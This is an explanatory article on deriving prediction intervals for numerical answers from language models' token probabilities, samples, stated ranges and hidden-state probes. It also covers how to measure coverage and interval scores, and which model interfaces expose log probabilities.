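# Prediction intervals from a language model's own uncertainty, and how often they contain the true value

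## What a prediction interval is and what a language model offers to build one

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain an unknown number with a stated probability. For example, a forecast might give a 90% probability that tomorrow's high will be between 18 and 23 degrees. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer numerical questions such as the population of a town, next month's inflation rate, the concentration at which a drug blocks a protein, or the mark an essay deserves. A reader given only a single number can't tell how far off it might be. Because a language model uses probabilities to produce its answer, researchers have tried to turn those probabilities, and other signs of the model's uncertainty, into intervals.

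An interval's nominal level is its declared probability. Coverage is the share of questions whose true value falls inside the interval. If a method produces 90% intervals for a hundred questions and 63 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 63%. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage and indicates overconfidence. Many papers on language models call prediction intervals "confidence intervals" or "credible intervals".

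### From a prompt to a distribution over numbers

Suppose a language model is asked how many lighthouses stand on an island's coast, and the true count is 60. The model receives the question as a string of tokens, the pieces of text (words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks) that make up its vocabulary. It computes a score for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

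Some models store 42 as a single token. Others write it digit by digit, and then the probability of the answer is a product:

P(42) = P(4) × P(2 | 4) × P(end | 42)

The last factor is the probability that the number stops there. Without it, the product would also include the probabilities of 420 and 4,200, which begin with the same digits. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, therefore put an end marker after every number in their prompts. Leaving the marker out is useful for finding the probability of a range. For example, the probability of writing "1", then a point, then "0" is the total probability of all numbers from 1.0 up to, but not including, 1.1.

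In free text, the probabilities of all numerals need not sum to one, because the model may also begin with "about" or decline to answer. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, avoid this by allowing only digit tokens, fixing the length of the number, padding it with leading zeros and stopping after the last digit. The products of the digit probabilities then sum to exactly one over all the numbers that the format permits.

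Suppose that the model in the lighthouse example always writes two digits and gives them these probabilities:

| Answer | First digit | Second digit, given the first | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.368 |
| 41 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| 42 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.184 |
| 43 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.060 |
| 55 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.020 |

The right-hand column shows the model's output distribution, which is the probability the model assigns to each number it could give in response to one prompt. A sample is one answer drawn at random from that distribution.

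The distribution also depends on a setting called temperature. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, users can set it between 0 and 2. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 2, the chance that the lighthouse answer starts with a 5 rises from 8% to about 23%; at 0.5, it falls below 1%. Near zero, the model writes 40 every time. An interval built from the model's answers would therefore widen at higher temperatures and shrink to a point near zero, even though the model's knowledge of lighthouses stays the same.

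Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the digit probabilities then depend on that reasoning. One run may end with nearly all the probability on 42, and another with nearly all of it on 50. The output distribution for the prompt is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so the digit probabilities from a single run can be much narrower than that distribution.

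### From the distribution to an interval

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. For a list of separate values, the usual convention is to take the smallest value at which the running total of probability reaches that share. In the lighthouse table, the total passes 5% at the first value, 40. It reaches 92% at 43 and passes 95% only at 50, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are 40 and 50. These are the bounds of the equal-tailed 90% interval, which leaves at most 5% of the probability on each side. The bounds of an equal-tailed interval with nominal level 1 − α are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles.

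The shortest interval is the narrowest range that holds enough probability. Here it runs from 40 to 43 and holds 92%. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, use both ideas on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They take equal-tailed quantiles from repeated samples and build the smallest set of values from token probabilities. To build the set, they rank the candidate values from most to least probable and add up their probabilities until the total exceeds the nominal level. The lowest and highest values in the set become the bounds. When the probability sits in two separate clumps, those bounds also enclose the gap between them, and the interval may no longer be the shortest.

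Equal-tailed bounds can be converted directly to another scale. For example, the logarithms of the bounds are the equal-tailed bounds for the logarithm of the quantity. This is useful for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, and it is generally not true of the shortest interval. The shortest interval leaves out the least probable values, so in a lopsided distribution it cuts off the long tail, as it does here with 50 and 55.

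The lighthouse count is fixed at 60, but a probability attached to it can be understood in two ways. It can be a degree of belief, given the information the model has, or it can describe how often a method succeeds across many questions. In the second sense, every answer in a large collection is fixed, but whether the interval for a randomly drawn question contains its answer is a matter of chance. A 90% method should succeed on nine such draws out of ten. Coverage measures this second kind of probability, so no single question can confirm or refute a nominal level. Coverage also depends on the collection as well as the model, and a set of harder questions may well give a different figure. The same reasoning applies to forecasts, except that their answers are not yet known.

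### Four signals and the access they need

Token probabilities are the most direct way to get the output distribution. For a short answer without reasoning, one call can return a large part of it, if the company running the model provides the probabilities. Interfaces that do usually give them as logarithms ("logprobs") and only for the most likely tokens, so the rest of the distribution is missing. OpenAI's limit is 20 tokens per position. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) rebuilds two-digit answers from the top five tokens, adds up the probability of the valid answers among them, and excludes any case where the total is below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. This safeguard is sensible, but it is a problem for building intervals because the cases most likely to be excluded are those in which the model spreads its probability widely.

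Repeated sampling requires only the ability to ask the model the same question many times. The user sorts the answers and reads off the quantiles. Requeima and colleagues draw 50 samples for each number they predict and report the median and a 95% interval. With 50 samples, each 2.5% tail contains only one or two answers, so the outer bounds are rough. Drawing more samples costs more. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, but the company charges for the tokens in all of them.

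A stated interval is a range the model writes because the prompt asks for one, for instance "give bounds that you are 90% sure contain the answer". This takes only one call and works with any model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) restricts its experiments to prompting because it is the only family of methods that works in a single pass on a closed commercial model. The model samples the bounds token by token, so a second request may produce different ones. Nothing in this process makes the bounds match the output distribution of the plain answer. The lighthouse model could write "30 to 70" although it never answers below 40 or above 55.

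Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token on the way to its probabilities. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, ask whether these already contain the spread of the answer before the model has written a digit. They gave series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and took the last token's hidden states from the final eight layers. On these they trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's next number, using 100 samples per series as training targets. For the 95% quantile, training penalizes a sample above the prediction 19 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which moves the prediction towards the value that only 5% of samples exceed. The probe estimates the order of magnitude separately from the scaled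 value, since otherwise the largest numbers would dominate the training. The trained probe gives an interval from one pass through the model, with no sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run), and each new model needs its own probe.

For the strongest commercial models, the choice of uncertainty signal now depends mainly on what the provider makes available. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests to the GPT-6 family must leave out both temperature and log probabilities unless the user sets reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned log probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. A reply to J_Kvt's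 question on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, says the change is intended for all 3.X models.

Users can still sample from such models, but with less control. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, that model's temperature is fixed at 1.0 and its reasoning is always on. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same restrictions for its successor. Token probabilities are easier to get elsewhere. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists DeepSeek's interface and a hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi among the services that return up to 20 token probabilities per position, though some endpoints for reasoning models may not. People who run an open model on their own machines can configure the serving software to return token probabilities, and can also read the model's hidden states.

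### Covering the model's answers and covering the truth

Suppose a different model answers the lighthouse question with a number from 40 to 44 in every sample, but the island has 60 lighthouses. The interval from 40 to 44 describes the model's output distribution well and would predict its next answer, but it misses the true value. A thousand more samples would estimate the bounds more precisely without widening the interval to include 60. Raising the nominal level from 90% to 99.9% would not help either, because the quantiles of a distribution cannot lie outside the range of its values.

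The literature calls both properties coverage, so readers need to check which one a paper measures. Piskorz and colleagues report that their 90% intervals contain between 90.5% and 91.3% of the language model's own samples across four synthetic datasets, which is close to the 90% target. When they applied a probe trained on synthetic series to real ones, the figure fell to 67.7%, compared with 88.5% for a probe trained on real series. These percentages measure how well the probe describes the model's output, not whether the model was right. They also compared single predictions with the true next value of the synthetic series. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562 and that of the model's own average answer was 0.0555, so the probe is a good substitute for the model, with about the same error.

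Epstein and colleagues checked intervals against the true answers to estimation questions. The 99% intervals that several small commercial models stated contained the true answer about 65% of the time. For one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, intervals built from token probabilities contained it 90% of the time, which is still below 99%. The probing study used different models and tasks, so the gap between its 91% and this 65% does not measure how much coverage drops when intervals are checked against the truth instead of the model's own answers. The results do show that high coverage of a model's own answers is little assurance of high coverage of the truth.

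An interval can also contain the true value but describe the model's answers poorly. The stated range of 30 to 70 contains the true count, but the model only ever answers between 40 and 55. Which property matters depends on the use. Someone using the interval in place of a hundred samples needs it to match the model's answers, and can check this by drawing more of them. If the interval is for deciding how many lamps to order for the lighthouses, it needs to contain the true count, and the only way to test that is on a set of questions whose answers are already known.

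## How to measure coverage and the quality of an interval

For question i in a test set, let yᵢ be the true value and let the interval run from lᵢ to uᵢ. Over N questions,

coverage = (1/N) × Σ 1[lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the true value lies inside the interval or exactly on a bound, and 0 otherwise.

### How precise a coverage figure is

A different set of questions from the same source would give a slightly different figure. If the questions are independent and the method's true coverage is c, the typical size of this chance variation is

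standard error = √(c(1 − c)/N)

If true coverage is 90%, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,000. For each test size, the table's third column gives the lowest measured coverage still compatible with a true coverage of 90% at the usual 5% significance level. The last column gives the true shortfall that a test of that size would detect about four times out of five.

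| Questions | Standard error | Lowest result compatible with 90% | Shortfall found four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% | about 10 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87% | about 4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88% | about 3 points |

A test of 100 questions is enough to detect a method whose 90% intervals cover only 65% of true values, but it can't reliably distinguish 90% coverage from 86%. Very high nominal levels need larger tests because misses are rare. If a method's true coverage is 97%, its intervals will contain the true value on all 100 questions about one time in twenty, so a perfect score is weak evidence that 99% intervals have 99% coverage.

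A published coverage figure should come with its own margin of error. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the measured coverage. It gives a range of 79% to 101% for 27 hits out of 30, and a range of zero width for 30 out of 30. In simulations from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), this formula was among the least accurate for small tests and high success rates. The Wilson interval did better. It pulls the estimate towards one half, much as if the test had included two more hits and two more misses. It gives 74% to 97% for 27 hits out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

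All of this assumes that the questions are independent. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from templates, for example by combining a country, a personality trait and a threshold. A model that is wrong about one country may then miss on several questions. If N questions come in groups of m, and the hits within a group have correlation ρ, the test measures coverage about as precisely as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions would. For example, a thousand questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 357 independent questions.

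### Width and the interval score

Coverage that matches the nominal level doesn't prove that the intervals are useful, because wide intervals can achieve any coverage. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a model that always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" has perfect coverage. A method could even reach exactly 90% by giving that answer to nine questions out of ten and an absurd interval that misses the true value to the tenth.

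An interval's width, u − l, is the simplest measure of how informative it is. Hobor and colleagues divide the width by the model's point estimate to compare quantities in different units, but this ratio becomes unstable when the estimate is close to zero. A single infinite interval also makes the average width infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) leaves infinite intervals out of its scores and reports their share separately.

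Among methods with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful. This is the principle that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. It gives no ranking when one method has narrower intervals and the other has better coverage. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines the two in one number. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

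interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest bound, if y lies outside)

A lower score is better. At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 20 to the score. Suppose the true value is 45. The interval from 20 to 40 misses by 5 and scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The interval from 10 to 60 contains the value, so it scores its width, 50. If the true value were 35, both intervals would contain it, and the narrow one would score better, with 20 against 50. The narrow interval also scores better when the true value is between 40 and 41.5, because the penalty for missing is then smaller than the difference in width, which is 30.

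The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, sets a trade-off at each bound. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the true value lies above the new bound. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by raising the bound until the chance of a higher value falls to 1 in 20, which is the 95% quantile. The same argument puts the lower bound at the 5% quantile.

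A score with this property is proper: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

where S(P, Q) is the average score of forecast P when the true value comes from distribution Q. The score is strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the minimum. Gneiting and Raftery use scores for which higher is better, so their inequality points the other way.

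The interval score is proper for the equal-tailed interval but not for the shortest one. In the lighthouse example, the equal-tailed 90% interval ran from 40 to 50 and the shortest from 40 to 43. If the true count came from that output distribution, the equal-tailed interval would score 12 on average and the shortest a worse 16.2, because the score penalizes the shortest interval heavily for missing 50 and 55. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that no score is proper for the shortest interval in the settings that matter in practice. A study that builds shortest intervals and ranks them by interval score therefore puts them at a disadvantage.

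### Scoring on logarithms

An interval score has the unit of the quantity. If a test mixes city populations with inflation rates, the populations decide the average. Taking logarithms of the bounds and of the true value before scoring removes this problem:

log interval score = ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(l/y) if y < l, or + (2/α) × ln(y/u) if y > u

The score now depends on ratios, so an interval from 20 to 40 and one from 20,000 to 40,000 both have width ln 2, or about 0.69. If the true value is 45, the interval from 20 to 40 scores about 3.05 and the one from 10 to 60 scores 1.79. Base-10 logarithms make the score smaller by a factor of 2.3, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base.

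The log version is still proper, since equal-tailed bounds carry over to the log scale. Epstein and colleagues give a proof for their estimation questions. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that errors on the log scale behave like relative errors, so an estimate 10% too high has an error of about 0.1 whatever the size of the quantity. When they scored seven COVID-19 forecasting models both ways, several changed rank, although the top model stayed the same.

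Two similar-looking shortcuts can make the score improper. The first is to take the logarithm of a score computed in the original units. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this ranked overconfident models best. The second is to divide the score by the true value. This penalizes errors more when the true value turns out small, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by shifting the interval downwards.

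### Pinball loss and CRPS

Pinball loss grades a single quantile. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level τ,

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.95, the pinball loss is the lopsided penalty that Piskorz and colleagues used to train their probe. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. For the interval from 20 to 40 and a true value of 45, the lower bound contributes 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and the upper bound 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. These add up to 6, and multiplying by 2/α = 20 again gives an interval score of 120.

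When a method gives a whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades all of it at once. With F(x) as the predicted probability of a value no greater than x,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

This is the squared gap between the predicted curve and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. An equivalent form is easier to compute from samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

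where X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster gains nothing by hiding uncertainty. The result has the unit of the quantity, and for a forecast that consists of one number it equals the absolute error. The lighthouse distribution, with a true count of 60, has an average distance of 18.2 and a spread credit of 1.2, which makes a CRPS of 17.0 lighthouses. Answering 42 every time would score 18.

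All proper scores rank a perfect forecast best, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data will resolve the difference. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and the wider spread, while the second has a mean of 80. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred, is slightly better for the first. A weighted average of interval scores that approximates the CRPS is better for the second, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. On this score, where lower is better, the second forecast gets 88.9 and the first 105.3, according to the later *Correction* (2022). The second forecast was probably more useful for planning hospital beds, since its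 high scenario of 128 beds would have prompted more preparation than the first forecast's 118.

### Average coverage and coverage within groups

Suppose a test has 1,000 easy questions and 300 hard ones. A method covers 990 of the easy ones (99%) and 180 of the hard ones (60%), so its overall coverage is 1,170 out of 1,300, or 90%. But its intervals miss the true value on four in ten hard questions, so a user who asks mostly hard questions will get coverage well below 90%.

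Qin and Andriushchenko found a gap of this kind when they let models search news articles before forecasting. Across all the models, 90% intervals contained the true value for about 86% of questions that took one round of search and about 65% of those that took five. They suggest that harder questions lead to more searching. This is more plausible than searching making the intervals worse, though the comparison can't rule that out.

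They also grouped questions by the size of the true value. Most models covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of values above 100,000. This comparison is harder to interpret because the group of very large values includes many that turned out larger than anyone had reason to expect, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss more than 10% of that group. It is safer to group questions by something known before the answer, such as the subject, the width of the interval or the size of the model's estimate.

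Smaller groups also have larger sampling errors. The 60% coverage on 300 hard questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Testing twenty groups at the 5% level will flag about one of them on average, even if coverage is correct in all twenty.

### Choices that change the result

Memorised answers can inflate coverage. If a model's training data included the exact figure, the model can give a narrow interval that contains it, which reveals little about its coverage on unfamiliar questions. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by filtering public datasets on randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain range of blood mercury, a figure unlikely to appear in any training text. For forecasts, the usual safeguard is to use questions resolved after the model's training data ends. Qin and Andriushchenko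 used questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026 and tested only models whose documented training data ended before that period. The same questions may not be a fair test of later models, whose training data may include the outcomes.

Many "true values" are themselves estimates. Hobor and colleagues ask about shares of a population and take the answers from surveys, sometimes with as few as 500 respondents in a group. At that size, a share of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. They calculate a margin of error for each true value, but their coverage formula only checks whether the survey figure lies inside the model's interval. The survey's sampling error therefore lowers measured coverage. If a forecaster's uncertainty is normally distributed and well calibrated, its 90% interval will contain the population value 90% of the time. But it will contain the survey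 figure only 86% of the time if the survey's standard error is half the forecaster's standard deviation, and 76% if the two are equal. The problem is greatest for good forecasters, whose uncertainty may be no larger than the survey's.

Differences in the size of the quantities affect widths and scores but not coverage, which has no unit. To adjust scores for size, researchers can take logarithms or divide by the score of a simple baseline. Renda and colleagues divide the model's average CRPS by that of an estimate made from five data points, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better. Because both averages cover all the quantities in a domain, those measured on the largest scales still affect the ratio most. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores standardized against a reference forecast are generally improper, though Bosse and colleagues describe rescaling average scores this way as established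 practice and largely harmless.

Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers. A common fix is to add a small constant a to the bounds and the true value before taking logs, but the choice of a can decide the result. An interval from 0 to 5 has a log width of 1.8 with a = 1 and of 8.5 with a = 0.001. Bosse and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference to values above 5a and almost none above 50a. Quantities that can be clearly negative, such as a company's profit, are better scored in their original units and reported separately.

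When answers are whole numbers, even an interval from a well-calibrated model often covers more than its nominal level, because there may be no bounds that hold exactly 90% of the output distribution. The lighthouse interval from 40 to 50, for example, holds 98%. Measured coverage somewhat above 90% therefore doesn't show that the intervals are too wide, and coverage below 90% is a worse result than it looks. The effect is strong in the work of Epstein and colleagues, who round every answer to a whole power of ten. With such rounding, counting only values strictly between the bounds would also turn many hits into misses.

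Refusals remove questions from the count, often the hard ones. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, the share of unusable responses ranged from 0 to 88.8%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Most were refusals or requests for clarification. DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort had the highest share because it often used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. Its median error was 5.9% on the few questions it answered. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. The low-effort setting looks four times as accurate largely because the questions it answered were easier.

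Researchers can bound how much refusals could affect coverage. Suppose a model answers 300 of 400 questions and its intervals contain the true value for 240 of those, or 80%. Its coverage on the full set would be 60% if it missed all the others and 85% if it got them all right. To compare two models, researchers can score only the questions that both answered, as Bosse and colleagues do for missing forecasts. The comparison is then fair, but it applies only to those questions.

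### A checklist for a published coverage figure

- Does the figure count true values, or the model's own samples?
- What was the nominal level, and how wide were the intervals? If there is an interval score, look for its scale, the base of any logarithm and any added constant.
- How many questions were there, and how many of them are really independent? With 100, a result of 85% is compatible with a true 90%.
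- Could the model have read the answers during training?
- How many questions went unanswered, and did every method face the same ones?
- Are the true values exact, estimated or rounded?
- Is there a breakdown by subject or difficulty, with groups fixed before the answers were known? The group closest to the intended use matters more than the average.

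## Computing an interval from token probabilities

When a language model must write exactly three digits, the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its three digits, with no need for an end marker. One way to build an interval is to compute this product for every number from 000 to 999 and read off the quantiles, but six digits would require a million products. Yan and colleagues give a shortcut, boundary marginalization, that computes the exact probability of any range, and the exact quantiles, from a few digit distributions. They designed it for training models on rounded and censored measurements, but the arithmetic works for any model whose digit probabilities a user can read.

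### The probability of a range

When all numbers have the same length, sorting them digit by digit from the left also sorts them by value. The three-digit numbers that begin with 3 therefore form an unbroken block, from 300 to 399. The block's total probability is P(3), the probability that the first digit is 3, because the probabilities of everything that can follow the 3 sum to one.

Suppose the threshold is 54 and the model writes two digits. A number no greater than 54 has a smaller tens digit, or begins with 5 and has a smaller units digit, or is 54 itself:

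P(Y ≤ 54) = P(tens < 5) + P(5) × P(units < 4 | 5) + P(54)

For a threshold z with digits z₁ to z_d, the general formula is

P(Y ≤ z) = Σⱼ P(z₁…zⱼ₋₁) × P(digit j < zⱼ | z₁…zⱼ₋₁) + P(z)

The sum runs over the d digit positions, and the first factor is 1 when j = 1. The formula needs the model's next-digit distribution only before each digit of the threshold. For 684, the inputs are the prompt alone, the prompt followed by 6, and the prompt followed by 68. Yan and colleagues call this sequence a path. Since the digits are known in advance, the user can feed them to the model with the prompt (teacher forcing) and read all three distributions in a single pass.

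A range has two ends, so it needs at most two paths. The example in their paper is the range from 237 to 684, which contains 448 numbers. It splits into these pieces:

- the two ends, 237 and 684
- the blocks 300–399, 400–499 and 500–599
- the rest of the 200s: 238, 239 and the blocks from 240–249 to 290–299
- the rest of the 600s: the blocks from 600–609 to 670–679, and 680 to 683

The probability of every piece can be computed from five digit distributions, one after the bare prompt and one each after the prompt followed by 2, 23, 6 and 68. This avoids computing 448 separate products.

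Subtracting P(Y ≤ 236) from P(Y ≤ 684) gives the same answer mathematically, but on a computer it fails for very improbable ranges because the two cumulative probabilities round to the same number. Yan and colleagues add up the pieces on a logarithmic scale to avoid this. In a stress test with a log probability of −120, subtraction returned zero and their method returned the correct value. Either calculation works for an interval that holds 90% of the probability.

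### Finding the bounds digit by digit

To find a quantile, the user chooses the digits from left to right. The search starts with a target t equal to the quantile's level, such as 0.05. At each position, the right digit is the first one at which the running total of probability reaches t. Before moving to the next position, the user rescales the target:

new t = (t − total probability of the smaller digits) / (probability of the chosen digit)

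The subtraction removes from the target the probability of the blocks entirely below the quantile. The division expresses the remainder as a share of the chosen block's probability.

Suppose a model's two-digit answers begin with 2, 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. After any of these, each units digit from 0 to 9 has probability 0.1. The bounds of the equal-tailed 90% interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

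| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Starting target | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Running total at each tens digit | 2: 0.10 | 2: 0.10, 3: 0.60, 4: 0.90, 5: 1.00 |
| Tens digit chosen | 2 | 5 |
| Rescaled target | (0.05 − 0) / 0.1 = 0.5 | (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Units digit at which the total reaches 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bound | 24 | 54 |

The interval runs from 24 to 54. The numbers below 24 have a total probability of 4%, and those above 54 have 5%, so the interval holds 91%. It holds 91% rather than 90% because the answers are whole numbers and the interval has to include all of 24, which has a probability of 1%. Leaving 24 out would put exactly 5% in the lower tail. The two-path method also gives 91%, as the sum of 0.01 for 24, 0.05 for 25 to 29, 0.80 for the thirties and forties, 0.04 for 50 to 53, and 0.01 for 54.

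Here, each rescaled target exactly equals a running total, so a tiny rounding error could move a bound to the next number. Software therefore needs a fixed rule for such ties.

The search reads the model's probabilities three times, for the tens digit, the units digit after 2 and the units digit after 5. In general, each bound takes one step per digit. Yan and colleagues checked their probabilities against full enumeration on a thousand possible outcomes, and the two differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵. However, "exact" refers only to the model's distribution over the permitted numbers. In their experiments, they scored trained models by likelihood and CRPS and did not report how often intervals contain the true value.

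### Making ordinary numbers fit the method

The calculation requires every number to have the same length, only one possible spelling, and one token per digit. Free-form answers to ordinary questions violate all three conditions.

If a model may write numbers of any length, those that begin with 3 include 3, 37 and 3,700, so P(3) combines the probabilities of small and large answers. To separate the two-digit ones, the user would need the probability that the model stops after 30, after 31 and so on, and the shortcut no longer works. Leading zeros solve this, but the user must then set a largest possible answer in advance.

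**Signs, decimals and exponents.** After a minus sign, larger digits mean smaller values. In a format such as 3e6, the exponent comes last although it matters most. Yan and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model write a position on a list of permitted values. On an evenly spaced list, position k stands for the value a + Δk, where a is the lowest permitted value and Δ the step. With a = −50 and Δ = 0.01, position 5230 means 2.30. For running times of computer code, they space 10,000 values evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.004 to 156 milliseconds, so that each is about 0.1% larger than the one before. The prompt explains the list, but a model without training in this format would have to convert its answer to a position without writing out the calculation, and could easily get it wrong. Plain digits with leading zeros are safer for such a model.

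A vocabulary may contain 42 as one token as well as 4 and 2 separately. The model can then write 42 in two ways, and the probability of 42 is the sum of their probabilities. Yan and colleagues always use single-digit tokens, even where the model's tokenizer would merge them, and they train the model on numbers split this way. A model without that training may rarely have seen such splits, so its digit probabilities could differ from those behind its normal answers. The method also works with larger units. If every three-digit group from 000 to 999 has its own token, each token acts as one "digit" with a thousand possible values.

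A model can write a thousand as "1000", "1,000", "one thousand" or "1e3", so the probability it gives that number is split among the spellings. Adding their probabilities gives the total for the number, provided that the user includes all the common spellings. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. Rewording a prompt shifts the probabilities of "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" from 38% and 17% to 20% and 35%, but their sum, the probability that the case is urgent, remains 55%.

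Allowing only digit tokens removes the spelling problem, but it can change the distribution. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its answer with 1 or 2. After a 1, it gives 90% of its probability to a second digit. After a 2, it gives a second digit only 30%, because it would usually write a decimal point. Without the restriction, 75% of its two-digit answers are in the teens (0.45 against 0.15). If the software allows only digits and rescales their probabilities at each step, that figure falls to 50%. The two distributions are close when nearly all the probability already falls on digits, so that share is worth recording at each step before rescaling.

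When only the order of magnitude matters, as in the questions Epstein and colleagues used, the answer can be short enough for its first token to contain most of the information. For longer numbers, a prompt that specifies a fixed format and includes several examples is a sensible start.

### When the list of probabilities is incomplete

A list of the 20 most likely tokens usually has room for all ten digits when each digit is its own token, but it can leave out the values that determine the interval when the tokenizer merges several digits into one token.

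Suppose each two-digit number in the example above were a single token. The 20 most likely tokens would be 30 to 49, which hold 80% of the probability. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives a 90% interval from 30 to 48, but that interval holds only 77% of the model's probability. The correct bounds, 24 and 54, are not among the 20 tokens.

Dixon's rule for such records is to treat missing probability as unknown rather than zero. The user can work out how far the bounds could move. If the model's answers always have two digits, the missing 20% could lie anywhere from 10 to 29 or from 50 to 99. No missing token can be more likely than the least likely one on the list, which has 3%. The lower bound could then be anywhere from 11 to 30 and the upper bound anywhere from 48 to 98. Ranges this wide show that the list can't support a 90% interval. If only 1% were missing, the bounds would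 barely move.

Most interfaces also return probabilities only at each step of the answer the model wrote. If it writes 37, the user sees the probabilities of all the tens digits, and those of the units digits after a 3. But the bounds in the example depend on the units digits after 2 and after 5. The model begins with each of these only one time in ten, so even 30 requests give only about a 92% chance of seeing both. If the interface lets users write the beginning of the model's answer, supplying the first digit and asking for the next takes far fewer requests.

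People who run a model themselves can do this directly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes forcing the required tokens into place and collecting the log probabilities at each step. Serving software can still limit which probabilities are available. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference software normally returns a chosen number of top tokens rather than the full list, and gives probabilities for text in the prompt only if the operator enables this at launch.

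### Which models return token probabilities in late 2026

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Google Gemini 3.X | No |
| Anthropic Claude | No |
| DeepSeek, hosted Kimi | Up to 20 per position, though some reasoning endpoints may not return them |
| Open models on the user's own machine | Yes, including for digits that the user supplies |

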